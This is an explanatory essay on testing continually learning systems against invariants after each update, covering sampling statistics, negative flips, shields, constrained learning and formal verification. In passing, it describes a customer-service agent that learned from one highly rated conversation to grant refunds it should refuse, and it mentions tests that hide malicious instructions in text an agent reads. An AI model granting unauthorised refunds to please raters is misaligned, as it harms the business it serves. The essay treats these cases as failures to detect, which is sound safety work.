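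Porter and colleagues advised the Department of Defense against systems that learn continuously during operations. They called continuous learning a misnomer, because such a system continuously changes and can get worse. Each change requires tests of the new behaviour and regression tests of the old. They recommended instead recording new experiences, having people check them, and periodically retraining the system, with a separate test event for each new version.

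Their second argument, that continuous learning would achieve little anyway, is much weaker now. At the time, OpenAI's game-playing bots needed 10,000 years of play to reach a level that takes a person about 10,000 hours, and a single military unit would never collect that much data. But the customer-service agent that learned to grant refunds changed its behaviour after one highly rated conversation. Faster learning also strengthens their first argument, because less experience is now enough to cause damage between two tests.

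Operators can follow the advice without giving up much. The robot's live version can stay fixed during the day while a second copy learns from its trips, and the copy takes over if it passes the tests that night. A customer-service agent can save new notes in a separate store and start using them after the suite has run. These arrangements delay updates by up to a day, which might matter on the first icy morning but rarely matters when the robot is learning which path is quickest.

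### Fleets that learn separately

A campus with 30 robots that each learn from their own trips soon has 30 different systems. A pass by one robot is weak evidence that another would pass, and running the two-and-a-half-hour suite on each takes 75 hours of simulation a night.

Testing only a few robots each night requires less testing but finds faults more slowly. If the operators test three robots a night in a fixed rotation, each robot is tested every ten days, and a fault that starts at a random time in one robot goes undetected for five days on average. If they pick three at random each night instead, the average rises to nine and a half days, because a faulty robot can go many nights without being picked.

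For units that must learn separately, Porter and colleagues suggest a tiered system modelled on how the armed forces recertify their operators. Each unit frequently runs simple checks of critical behaviour. An expert runs more detailed diagnostics less often. From time to time, all the units return to a common version through a formally tested upgrade.

For the robots, this might mean that each one runs five simulated ramps while it charges in the morning, a technician runs the full suite on each robot once a month, and the operators install one tested version on all 30 every quarter. Installing the quarterly version erases what each robot has learned about its own routes unless the operators include those route records in the training. The five morning ramps should include cases near the boundary, because the full suite runs only once a month.

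The operators could also pool the records from all 30 robots, train one new version and test it once. This makes thorough testing practical, but any fault the suite misses then reaches every robot at once. Installing the new version on only two robots for the first week limits the damage. The operators would still have to check for physical differences between robots, since one with worn brakes can fail on a ramp where the same software stops the others.

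### Rerunning only part of the suite

Developers of ordinary software save time by rerunning only the tests that a change could affect. Their tools trace which parts of the program depend on the edited code. Qin and colleagues tried this approach on retrained modules and found that it didn't usefully narrow down the tests. Selecting tests by changes to the training code picked none, because the code was the same for every version, while selecting them by changes to the weights file picked all of them, because that file was different every time.

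The researchers studied a simulated two-armed robot that had to put a peg in a hole. The robot worked in four phases (reaching, grasping, lifting and placing), with a separate learned module for each. They trained four versions of every module, then replaced one module at a time with another version, which gave 48 possible updates. They measured each combination over 100 attempts.

A full retest ran the complete robot with its new module. The alternative was a probe that measured how often each module completed the task when it controlled the robot alone. The researchers probed each module once and reused the result, so deciding on an update needed no further runs. Their hybrid method used the probe results if the old and new modules' success rates differed by at least 10 percentage points, and otherwise ran the full retest.

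Each method's decisions were compared with a strict reference, which counted an update as good only if the robot's measured success rate rose. By that standard, 24 of the 48 updates were bad.

| Method | Agreement with the reference | Bad updates accepted, out of 24 | Share of full retesting cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every update | 50.0% | 24 | 0% |
| Probe only | 75.0% | 11 | 0% |
| Full retest | 75.0% | 12 | 100% |
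| Hybrid | 81.25% | 9 | 50% |

The full retest did no better than the probe, partly because it accepted drops of up to five percentage points and the reference it was scored against did not. All 12 bad updates it let through fell within that allowance. When the researchers used only 30 attempts per combination, the measurements were too coarse to show many small drops, and full retesting seemed clearly best, at 87.5% agreement. The hybrid's lead over the full retest comes from three updates and could be chance, though the hybrid also beat retesting a random half.

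For an invariant suite, the most important result is that the best method accepted nine bad updates. That may be tolerable if the updates only make a robot slightly worse at putting pegs in holes, but not if they could make it drive down a steep ramp. Operators can use such methods to save time on ordinary tests of skill, and use some of that time to run the whole invariant suite for every update. The robot's behaviour at a ramp depends on its camera, route planner and brakes together, so replacing any one of them is a reason to rerun every ramp test.

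Selection can still help decide which tests to run first. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) compares 13 ways of choosing tasks for testing AI agents on a limited budget, using ten public benchmarks with 12 to 101 agents each. It rates them by how well the chosen tasks estimate an agent's overall success rate and how early they reveal a failure. Only the second criterion is useful for an invariant, because one violation is enough to stop the release and skip the remaining hours of simulation.

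### How often developers rerun tests

Regression tests used to be rare in machine-learning projects. *An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild* (Openja, Khomh and colleagues, 2023) examined 11 open-source projects and found such tests in only three, where they made up an average of 1.43% of the test cases. One of the three, nupic, reran a benchmark after every change to check that its predictions hadn't become less accurate. That benchmark measures average performance and doesn't check an invariant.

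A newer study of software agents, *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026), reports that 137 of 157 projects (87.3%) had conventional tests. About half had evaluations, benchmarks or similar tests of what the agent chooses to do, and only eight had tests that attack the agent, for example with malicious instructions hidden in text it reads. The two studies counted different things, so they don't show how much regression testing has grown, and neither counts how many teams rerun a fixed set of tests for forbidden outcomes after each update. Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, has some of the parts needed for such testing, since its evaluations cover how the agent uses its memory and whether results have become worse.

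## Reading the results and spotting early deterioration

After a night of testing, the lender has 400 outputs from a frozen copy of its system, and somebody has to decide whether the update can be deployed. How hard that decision is depends on whether the system always gives the same output for the same input.

### When the output never varies

A scoring model with frozen weights normally gives an application the same score every time, so each case needs only one run. The lender holds back the update if any output is a violation, even when the other 399 of 400 outputs are correct refusals.

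A missing result doesn't count as a pass. If the simulator crashes halfway through a ramp test, nobody knows what the robot would have done, and the testers need to run the case again.

Sometimes the mistake is in the test. If somebody types a friction coefficient of 0.02 instead of 0.2 into the simulator, the robot in the stored ramp case needs about 11 metres to react and brake but has only 5, so retraining won't help.

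*Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to tell such failures apart. Its tool gives each task to a second program, a planner that uses the same actions and simulator as the robot to search for a safe sequence of actions. If the planner finds one and the robot still fails, the robot is at fault. If no safe sequence exists, the task was impossible. The planner searches only to a limited depth, so failing to find a safe sequence doesn't prove that none exists. For a ramp test, it is often enough to check whether full braking from the start would stop the robot in time.

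### When the output varies

Suppose a customer-service agent grants an unjustified refund with probability p each time it gets the request. The chance that it behaves correctly in all of n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing at least one violation is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Runs | Chance of seeing a violation, p = 1% | Chance of seeing a violation, p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
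| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% |

Ten clean runs are therefore weak evidence. Three hundred clean runs support the claim that the failure rate is below about 1%, because a higher rate would have produced at least one violation more than 95% of the time. They don't show that the agent never grants the refund. If it receives 500 such requests a day, a failure rate just under 1% means nearly five unjustified refunds a day.

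Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3 ÷ n, so testers need ten times as many runs to rule out a rate one-tenth as high. *AgentAssay* puts the cost of a complex run on a leading model at $5 to $15, so 3,000 runs of a single test case would cost $15,000 to $45,000.

Testers could remove the variation by making the model always choose its most likely next word, as Sheng and Lu (2026) did in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* to get reproducible answers when comparing model versions. But if the live agent chooses its words with some randomness, a violation that occurs in one conversation out of a hundred may never appear in the test.

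*AgentAssay* treats a regression as a fall in the success rate that exceeds a chosen size. It estimates that testers need about 100 runs per scenario to detect a fall of 10 percentage points, if they accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing a real fall. This works well for testing whether an agent still sends customers to the right department, but not for testing an invariant, where a single genuine violation in 300 runs is enough to fail the update.

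The formula also assumes *independence*, meaning that the result of one run doesn't make the same result more likely in another. Suppose the testing software saves each reply and reuses it nine times. The 300 runs then count as only 30, and the chance of catching a 1% failure rate drops from 95% to 26%. Runs also depend on each other if the agent misbehaves only when its search finds a certain outdated help page, because all 300 will pass on a night when the page doesn't come up. Restoring the memory before each run and spreading the runs over different times and search results helps, though testers can rarely be sure they have removed every dependence between runs.

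And the 300 runs all use the same request. A customer who words it differently might get the refund every time.

### False alarms and lucky passes

The lender and the robot's operators will also track ordinary measures, such as average accuracy or delivery time, and these vary by chance. If each nightly comparison with last week's figure has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 30 nights is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. With 40 such measures, the testers can expect an average of two false alarms a night, and they will soon stop reading the alarms.

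One remedy is to divide the 5% among the 40 measures, so that each has a 0.125% chance of a false alarm and the whole set raises one on at most one night in 20. With this stricter threshold, testers will miss more small declines unless they run more tests. Alternatively, they can keep the 5% threshold for each measure and repeat any alarming comparison with fresh runs, since two false alarms in a row happen by chance only once in 400 comparisons.

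When a test finds a violation, testers should examine that run rather than repeat the test. If the agent grants the unjustified refund in 1% of runs, a repeat will pass 99% of the time, and testers who accept the repeat will dismiss nearly every real violation they find. If the payment record shows a refund to a customer who had no right to one, the violation counts. If the test environment gave the agent the wrong order history, testers can discard the run and record why. Such faults are common enough to check for. *AgentAssay* cites research on large software projects in which 2% to 16% of test failures came from tests that pass and fail without any change in the code.

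Repeated testing can produce lucky passes too. An agent with a 1% violation rate has a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a violation. If its developers submit a slightly changed version every night without fixing the fault, the chance that at least one version passes within 20 nights is 63%. Testers can reduce this risk by requiring more runs of any case that has failed recently. With 900 runs, the chance of a lucky pass on any one night falls to about 0.01%.

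### Judging free text

An agent can refuse a refund in thousands of acceptable ways, so testers can't look for one exact wording. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) instead recommends checking properties that should hold in every run.

Measuring how similar two texts are doesn't solve the problem. "We can give you a refund" and "We cannot give you a refund" share five of their six words, while "Unfortunately, this purchase doesn't qualify" shares no words with either but is also a good refusal.

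*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024), a study of how language models change between versions, shows how unstable such scores can be. The researchers had two generations of Meta's Llama model summarise conversations and scored each summary by its word overlap with a reference summary. The average score rose only slightly, from 32.06 to 32.28, yet 49% of the summaries scored lower with the newer model. A test that failed on any drop would have failed for about half the summaries. The researchers also report the average size of the drops, which is more useful for summaries but still doesn't show whether a summary contains something forbidden.

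For the refund case, the constraints might be that the agent pays no refund, promises none and invents no company policy. A program can check the first from the payment record, but a person or a locked model has to judge the other two. Testers should check each constraint separately, because an agent that pays nothing still does harm if it writes "your refund is on its way".

### Margins

In the drifting lending system, an alarm on the margin would warn the lender long before the applicant with no income gets a loan.

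Her score starts at −5 and the system approves anyone above 0, so her margin at release is 5. After n updates it is

6 × 0.999ⁿ − 1

Suppose the lender sets an alarm to sound when the margin falls below 2.5, half its original value. This happens when 0.999ⁿ drops below 3.5 ÷ 6, which gives n > 538.7, so the alarm sounds at update 539. The decision doesn't change until update 1,791. If the system updates nightly, the alarm sounds about 18 months after release, and the lender has almost three and a half years to fix the problem before the decision changes. With a hundred updates a day, the alarm sounds after about five days, and the lender has less than two weeks.

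An alarm isn't a violation, so the lender can keep using the update while somebody looks for the cause. A deadline based on a straight-line estimate can be too early or too late. The applicant lost half her margin in 539 updates, so a straight line puts the first wrong approval at about update 1,078. That is far too early, because the weight shrinks more slowly as it gets smaller. Other kinds of damage speed up, which would make the estimate too late.

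Margins also help when results vary. Suppose the robot stops 60 centimetres before the edge on average, and individual stops typically differ from that average by about 5 centimetres. The average of 20 stops should vary by only about 1 centimetre from one night to the next. If that average falls to 52 centimetres, something has almost certainly changed, even though all 20 runs passed. *AgentAssay* makes the same point about agents, whose runs contain much more information than a pass-or-fail verdict. Its method for summarising an agent's steps and tool use detected 86% of regressions in an experiment where pass-or-fail results detected none, according to the tool's own developer.

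A margin measured on the system's own score is meaningful only relative to its other scores. Suppose learning halves every score, so that the applicant with no income goes from −5 to −2.5 and ordinary borrowers go from 1 to 0.5. Her margin has halved, but so has the gap between her and the ordinary borrowers, and every decision is the same. Testers can detect this by recording the scores of some ordinary applicants alongside hers. In the drifting example those scores stay at 1 throughout, so the lender would know that her position had changed relative to theirs. A physical margin, such as a distance in centimetres, doesn't have this problem.

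Some failures come without warning. The service agent that learned to grant refunds changed after a single high rating. Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs in updates to language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For multiple-choice questions, they tried the gap between the scores of the model's top two answers, which is effectively a margin. They also tried the model's confidence and several measures of how much the update had changed its behaviour.

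No single warning sign was best for every task or update. Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simple maths, while measures that compared the two versions more often added information on harder maths and code. Combining several comparisons rarely beat the best single one. The old model's low confidence accounted for some, but not all, of the answers that went wrong, and for fewer of them as the tasks got harder. A shrinking margin is therefore a good reason to investigate, but the test is still needed when the margin is steady.

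### When there is no score

Some suppliers give the lender only a decision, "approve" or "refuse". The lender can still get something like a margin by adjusting the application until the decision changes. It takes the applicant with no means, adds a monthly income of $4,000, and checks that the system approves. Then it tries $2,000, and keeps halving the range in which the decision changes. After twelve halvings, it knows the lowest approved income to within a dollar. If that income was $1,800 at release, $1,100 in March and $400 in June, the system is getting closer to approving applicants with no means.

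Searching for the lowest approved income gives early warning only if the system uses the amount an applicant earns. The simple lending system in the drifting example checks only whether an applicant has any income. Its lowest approved income would be $1 at every update until the invariant broke, so the search would give no warning and the lender would have to insist on seeing the scores.

For an agent, testers can write a series of ten increasingly persuasive requests. In the first, a customer politely asks for a refund they have no right to. In the tenth, the customer claims that a manager has already agreed. If the agent refused all ten at release and now gives in at the ninth, that is a violation and an early warning that it may start giving in to the first eight. If writing such a series is impractical, testers can use the share of violations over many runs as a rough measure, though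 all those runs take time and computing power.

### Negative flips

Outside the invariant suite, the lender wants to know whether an update has made new mistakes. Its accuracy on past applications can't answer that. Suppose accuracy rises from 90% to 92% on 1,000 applications where the lender knows the right decision:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 870 | 30 |
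| Old version wrong | 50 | 50 |

The 30 applications that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong are *negative flips*, and the 50 that changed the other way are *positive flips*. Accuracy rises by 5% − 3% = 2 percentage points. From the two accuracy figures alone, the lender would know that the new version gets 80 applications wrong, but any number of those, from none to all 80, could be new mistakes.

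The *negative flip rate* is usually the share of all cases that flip, here 3%. Sheng and Lu instead divide by the number of cases the old version got right, which gives 30 ÷ 900 = 3.3%. The two figures differ more when the old version's accuracy was low, so rates from different studies aren't always comparable.

A flip is a mistake only if the stored answer is still correct. January's refusal of the ski instructor, for example, no longer is. Comparing each version only with the previous night's can miss slow damage, because a tiny flip rate every night adds up, so it makes sense to compare each version with the release snapshot as well.

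### How common flips are, and how to reduce them

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) introduced the measure in *Positive-Congruent Training* for models that recognise objects in photographs. They trained the same network twice on the same pictures, varying only the random choices that training involves, and treated the second model as an update of the first. The two had almost the same accuracy, but 6.44% of the test pictures were negative flips.

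They then made the new model imitate the old one while it learned, and made the imitation count six times as much on pictures that the old model had got right. This cut the flips to 2.35%, while the error rate rose slightly, from 30.29% to 30.47%. Making the imitation count 21 times as much raised the flips to 6.94%. The best result, 1.70%, came from averaging the outputs of 16 networks for each version, old and new. That means running 16 networks for every picture, which Yan and colleagues consider impractical at large scale.

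Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, found the same problem in models that classify text. In their main comparison, which covered four tasks, every update flipped at least 1.98% of the answers. Averaged over seven tasks, training the new model to imitate the old one reduced flips by 30.6% when they retrained the same kind of model and by 36.3% when they moved to a larger one. A vote among five models reduced them by 55.9% and 20.6%, respectively. But imitation increased flips on two of the seven tasks when the model stayed the same size.

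These early experiments replaced one model with another. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023) came closer to an adaptive system in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* by adding new training data to old. They trained the old model further on the combined data, then took a weighted average of its old and new weights. This cut negative flips to as little as a third while keeping the gain in accuracy. The method assumes that the developer still has all the old data, but a system that learns from one customer after another may not keep it.

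The choice of old version to average with also matters. In the drifting lending system, averaging each update equally with the one before it would only halve the speed of the drift, and the first wrong approval would come at update 3,583 instead of 1,791. Averaging each update with the release version would hold the weight near −6 indefinitely, but it would also hold back everything else the system learned.

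Negative flips still occur in larger language models. When Echterhoff and colleagues moved from Llama 1 to Llama 2 and trained both for a test of everyday understanding, accuracy rose only from 72.74% to 72.91%, but 10.27% of the answers were negative flips. Their training method reduced that to about 6.1%. It helped much less when the new model was far better than the old one, and in one such update it slightly increased the flips.

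*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) uses the measure to limit how many correct answers a model may lose while learning to decline questions it can't answer. The lender would face the same trade-off if it taught its system to refer more applicants to staff.

Reducing one kind of flip can increase another. In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) studied image models trained to withstand *adversarial examples*, pictures with tiny changes designed to fool the model. They counted a robustness flip whenever an attack failed against the old model but succeeded against the new one. Even when the new model was more robust on average, roughly 2% to 6% of the pictures flipped this way.

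They then took ten updates with many such flips and applied the imitation method that Yan and colleagues had designed for ordinary mistakes. Flips in accuracy fell by an average of 1.58 percentage points, but flips in robustness rose by 11.05 points, and in the worst case went from 5.25% to 40.35%. The method trains only on ordinary pictures, which probably explains much of this rise. A version that included attacks in training and checked both kinds of flip reduced accuracy flips by 1.00 point and left robustness flips almost unchanged. If the lender trains its system to keep its old answers on past applications and then checks only those, the system could become less resistant to fraudsters without the lender noticing.

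None of these methods eliminated flips. Some flips may be acceptable for photographs, but a 1.70% rate would be far too high for an invariant, so a lender that uses these methods still needs its gate.

### When one verdict hides a change

Negative flips are usually counted from one verdict per case. Huo, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *One Verdict Is Not Enough*, show what this can miss. They tested Nvidia's Cosmos 3 Nano and Meta's V-JEPA 2, two *world models*, which learn to predict how a scene will develop. Each of the 506 tests paired a video of something physically possible, such as a barrier blocking a solid object, with a video of something impossible, such as the object passing through the barrier. The model had to pick the possible one.

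Each system took every test at four settings. For Cosmos, these were the number of video frames it received, from 12 to 42. For V-JEPA 2, they set how much of the video it used as context for its predictions. The outputs didn't vary from run to run, so any difference came from the setting. Huo and colleagues sorted the tests by how many of the four verdicts were correct and called a two-two split inconclusive:

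| Correct verdicts | Cosmos 3 Nano | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 175 | 190 |
| 3 | 111 | 38 |
| 2 (inconclusive) | 90 | 36 |
| 1 | 76 | 38 |
| 0 | 43 | 204 |
| Incomplete | 11 | 0 |

Testing at only one setting would have missed much of this. In 111 tests, Cosmos was right at three settings and wrong at the fourth, so whether it passed depended on which setting the tester chose.

They then kept V-JEPA 2 and the videos the same and changed only the *harness*, the software that runs the tests and calculates the scores. The first change corrected a mistake that had included zeros from empty entries in the average. The second deliberately changed how the harness scored the predictions.

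| Harness | Tests with a majority verdict | Majority correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the mistake | 470 | 227 | 48.3% |
| Mistake corrected | 470 | 228 | 48.5% |
| New scoring | 442 | 226 | 51.1% |

Correcting the mistake moved accuracy by 0.2 points, but it changed the number of correct verdicts in 11 tests. Six tests got better and five got worse, so the changes almost cancelled out. In eight of the 11, the number of correct verdicts went from four to zero or from zero to four.

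The new scoring raised accuracy by 2.6 points, while the number of tests with a correct majority fell from 228 to 226. Accuracy could still rise because it excludes inconclusive tests, and there were 28 more of them. Of the 506 tests, 114 got worse and 100 got better. A check for negative flips in the majority verdict would have missed 43 of the tests that got worse, because their majority stayed the same. In 35 of them the model went from four correct verdicts to three, and in the other eight it went from one to none.

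Huo and colleagues caution that they chose to treat the two changes as regressions only after seeing the results, that both changes involve one system, and that all the videos come from one artificial benchmark. A setting with few frames may have missed the impossible moment, which isn't the model's fault. V-JEPA 2 was also right no more often than chance, so its changed verdicts may matter less than a good system's would.

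A majority vote is the wrong way to combine verdicts in an invariant suite, because a robot that stops at three camera settings but drives down the ramp at the fourth has broken the invariant. A change in the results can also come from the harness, so whenever testers change it, they should rerun the last released snapshot with the new harness before they test any update. If the snapshot's results differ from its earlier results, learning didn't cause the change.

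### Do corner cases reveal wider damage?

Passing the invariant suite does not show that the whole system is healthy. Learning could have done a lot of harm elsewhere even if the robot still stops at a 25° ramp and the lender still refuses people with nothing.

Extreme inputs are often among the last to fail, because they are so clear-cut that they have wide margins. Suppose every applicant's score rises by 0.01 at each update. A doubtful applicant with a margin of 1 gets a loan after 100 updates, while an extreme applicant with a margin of 5 stays refused for 500. For the 400 updates in between, the lender approves people it should refuse, while the test on the extreme applicant keeps passing.

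A failure is much more informative than a pass. Suppose one update in ten does broad damage, and that a test case with a wide margin fails after 20% of the damaging updates and 0.1% of the others, while a case with a narrow margin fails after 80% of the damaging updates and 5% of the others.

| Stored case | Chance of broad damage if it fails | Chance of broad damage if it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Wide margin | 96% | 8% |
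| Narrow margin | 64% | 2% |

The chance was 10% before the test. A failure of the wide-margin case raises it to 96%, but a pass only lowers it to 8%, so testers learn almost nothing from a pass. A pass on the narrow-margin case is more reassuring, but that case also gives more false alarms. Testers who want early warning of general decline can therefore store some doubtful cases from outside the invariant region and treat a change in them as a reason to investigate. They can also watch the extreme cases' margins, which start to shrink at the first update in both examples.

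These percentages hold only if harmless updates rarely make an extreme case fail. An extreme case can also fail when the damage is narrow. In the drifting lending system, learning harmed only the decisions about people with no income, so the lender would have been wrong to conclude from the failure that the rest of the scoring had decayed. After a failure, testers can run nearby cases and a sample of ordinary ones on the same snapshot to find out how far the damage extends.

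An input that looks extreme may still have a narrow margin. A heavy robot on wet leaves is close to the physical limit of its brakes, so that case may be the first to fail. Testers have to measure the margin because they can't judge it by how unusual the input looks.

Failures in a single component are even weaker evidence that the whole system has deteriorated. *RAGFlip* (2026) compared three newer search components with an older one in systems where a language model answers from the passages that the search finds. It counted a flip whenever the new component no longer found a passage that the old one had found for a question. Only 15% to 21% of flips turned a correct final answer into a wrong one, mostly because the model had already been getting the other questions wrong. That was still well above the 1% to 7% in comparison samples without flips. Similarly, a robot's camera software could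 start to mislabel a ramp while a tilt sensor still stops the robot in time.

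## Enforcing an invariant as well as testing it

If the lender knows it must refuse people with no means to repay, a programmer could write that rule into the loan software so that it overrides the learned model. The robot's makers could do the same for slopes steeper than 8°. A suite of invariant tests then seems an indirect way to find mistakes that a few lines of code would prevent.

This is a serious objection. Testers can check an invariant automatically because a program can recognise a forbidden output. The same program could run in the live system as a *guard*, a separate component that blocks or replaces forbidden outputs. It seems, then, that a guard could stop anything a test could detect.

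But in live use, a guard has to rely on the robot's sensors or the lender's records, and either can be wrong. In a stored case, testers know the facts because they set the ramp to 8.5° and invented the applicant with no means. The objection is a good reason to enforce an invariant wherever possible, but the enforcement needs testing too.

### Guards on the output

The lender's guard can be a single condition in the program that pays out loans. If the records confirm that an applicant has no means, the program sends the application to staff, whatever score the model gave it. This check takes almost no work to add, and a lender without one should add it.

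The robot's guard has to plan ahead, because braking may no longer work once the wheels are on the slope. Researchers in *reinforcement learning*, where a system learns from rewards by trial and error, call this kind of guard a *shield*. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, built shields in four steps:

1. Write the safety rule in a formal language that can express the order of events.
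2. Build a simplified model of how the surroundings can respond to each action.
3. Find every situation from which the system can stay safe, however the surroundings respond within that model.
4. While the system runs, allow only actions that keep it in those situations.

One of their examples is a 100-litre water tank. Its valve lets in up to 2 litres a second and, once opened, must stay open for at least three seconds. The shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because another 6 litres could flow in before the valve can close.

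The guarantee doesn't depend on what the system has learned. *Follow the STARs* (2025) describes shields as treating the learned system as a black box, so operators can keep the same shield through every update. The main drawback is that somebody has to build an accurate model of the surroundings. If the real inflow can reach 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres can add 9 litres and flood the room even with the shield on.

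*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that developers seldom know these dynamics in advance. Its method learns them from samples and plans for the worst case that is plausible given those samples. This makes shields more practical, but the guarantee holds only with high confidence. *RECREG* (2026) also offers a version that uses a learned model, and that version's guarantee depends on "correct model calibration".

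Some shields also allow a small risk by design. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent had to cross slippery ground beside lava. With risk limits of 1% and 0.1%, shielded agents still had a few accidents during training. An unshielded agent earned a reasonable reward but had accidents throughout training, so reward alone would have been a poor measure of its safety.

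### Limits on the learning step

Developers can also prevent an update from damaging learned behaviour. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) describes an early method, GEM, which stores a few examples from each earlier task. Before each learning step, GEM checks whether the proposed change would make the model worse on any task's stored examples. If so, it replaces the change with the closest one that wouldn't.

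Take the robot that stops when its warning signs add up to more than 4, and whose training on wet leaves also made it drive down the ramp. With the ramp in memory, GEM would adjust the step:

| | Before | Ordinary update | Update with the ramp in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight for tilted ground | 2 | 2 | 2.75 |
| Weight for hidden paving | 3 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Weight for slipping wheels | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
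| Total at the ramp | 5, stops | 3.5, drives | 5, stops |
| Total on wet leaves | 5, stops | 2, drives | 2.75, drives |

The robot still learns to cross the leaves, and the ramp's total stays at 5.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato tested GEM on 20 tasks, each with handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. After five passes through each task, average accuracy was 89% with GEM and 43% with ordinary training. Accuracy on earlier tasks still fell by about 2 percentage points with GEM, and by 40 without it. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato claim only that a permitted step is "unlikely" to worsen performance on earlier tasks, because the check relies on small steps and representative examples. It does not protect performance on a ramp unlike any in memory.

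*A Lifelong Learning Approach to Mobile Robot Navigation* (2020) recommends GEM for robots with little memory on board, since a few stored examples are often enough. But every learning step requires extra calculations for each earlier task. *Sequential Learning in the Dense Associative Memory* (2024) warns that as tasks accumulate, their constraints can leave the model so little freedom that it learns new tasks very poorly. A-GEM, a variant that needs less computation, protects only the average over earlier tasks, according to *Efficient Continual Learning in Neural Networks with Embedding Regularization* (2019). That makes it a bad choice for enforcing an invariant, because gains elsewhere could offset a loss at the ramp.

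More recent methods offer stronger guarantees by limiting the model's weights. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) calculate a range for each weight such that the model meets a requirement as long as every weight stays within its range. After an update, the program moves any weight outside its range to the nearest permitted value.

In the drifting lending system, an applicant with no income scores b + w. Suppose the lender keeps b between 0.5 and 1.5 and w between −8 and −4. The score then cannot exceed 1.5 − 4 = −2.5. Weight decay would shrink w only as far as −4, so the wrong approval at update 1,791 would not happen.

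A neural network has far more weights, and its permitted ranges are harder to calculate. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates become less precise in deeper and wider networks, which can leave the early layers almost unable to learn. The guarantee in their experiments is for a minimum average accuracy, which can still allow an occasional forbidden output.

In *SafeAdapt*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) came closer to an invariant by requiring a safe choice in every dangerous position. They trained an agent to cross a small grid with holes in it, trained it further on a second layout, then returned it to the first. After ordinary training, it chose safely in 88% of the dangerous positions, but only 10% of its runs were safe. With limits on the weights, both figures were 100%, and the agent learned the second layout equally well. But the method needs a finite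 list of positions, which a robot on a real campus doesn't have.

### Algorithms with a built-in safety test

A learning algorithm can also withhold a new version until it has enough evidence that the version is safe. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, 2019) proposes a framework for such algorithms. The algorithm it describes uses one part of the data to find a promising solution and the other to calculate a cautious upper limit on the solution's bad behaviour. If the limit is acceptable, the algorithm returns the solution. Otherwise it returns "no solution found", and an adaptive system could keep its old version.

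The guarantee has the form

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is the data, a(D) is the solution that the algorithm returns, and g measures bad behaviour, where any value above zero is unacceptable. The user chooses g and δ, the highest acceptable chance of returning a bad solution.

Thomas and colleagues tried this on insulin doses for a simulated person with diabetes. A standard algorithm often proposed doses that made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. The algorithm with a safety test never proposed such doses in 200 trials, and it could improve treatment with one to five months of data. They note that the framework doesn't address bad behaviour that the user never considered, and invariant tests have the same weakness.

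Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, applied the method to small language models. They allowed a 10% chance of returning an unsafe model and found no failures in 30 trials. That is consistent with the guarantee, but 30 trials are too few to rule out a failure rate just under 10%. A second learned model judged the harmfulness of the answers, so the result depends on that model's accuracy. The guarantee also assumes that users keep sending the same mix of requests as in training, which is doubtful for a system in use for years.

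Frequent updates weaken the guarantee further. If δ is 5% and the lender updates every night, the guarantee allows an average of up to 18 unsafe updates a year. The measure g is also usually an average. The lender could define it as the rate of wrong approvals in the invariant region minus 0.1%, but it would need about 3,000 cases with no wrong approvals to show with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 0.1%.

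*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that such an algorithm can certify its own solution but can't regulate a model that someone else has trained. A lender that buys its scoring model would have to rely on a gate instead.

### Proof after an update

Instead of testing a sample of inputs after an update, developers can use formal verification to cover the whole region. Suppose the lending model scores applicants as

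1 − 6z + 0.3y

where z is 1 for somebody with no income and y is the number of years at the same address, capped at ten. For people with no income, the score is lowest at −5, when y is 0, and highest at −2, when y is 10. The system approves only scores above zero, so this short calculation proves that it refuses everyone in the region.

If learning raises the weight on y from 0.3 to 0.65, the highest score becomes −5 + 6.5 = 1.5, and the proof fails. The calculation also produces a counterexample, an applicant with no income who has spent ten years at the same address. A stored case with five years would have scored −1.75 and passed.

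For a neural network, the program calculates a range of possible outputs layer by layer. The range is often too wide to settle the question, so the program divides the region into smaller pieces and checks each one. It may run out of time before finding a proof or a counterexample.

An adaptive system needs a new proof after every update, but it can sometimes reuse earlier work. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) proves a result for a range of weights and keeps it until a weight leaves that range. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) reuses the way the old proof divided the region. Reuse should suit small nightly updates best, because *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) says that many old results no longer apply after a large change.

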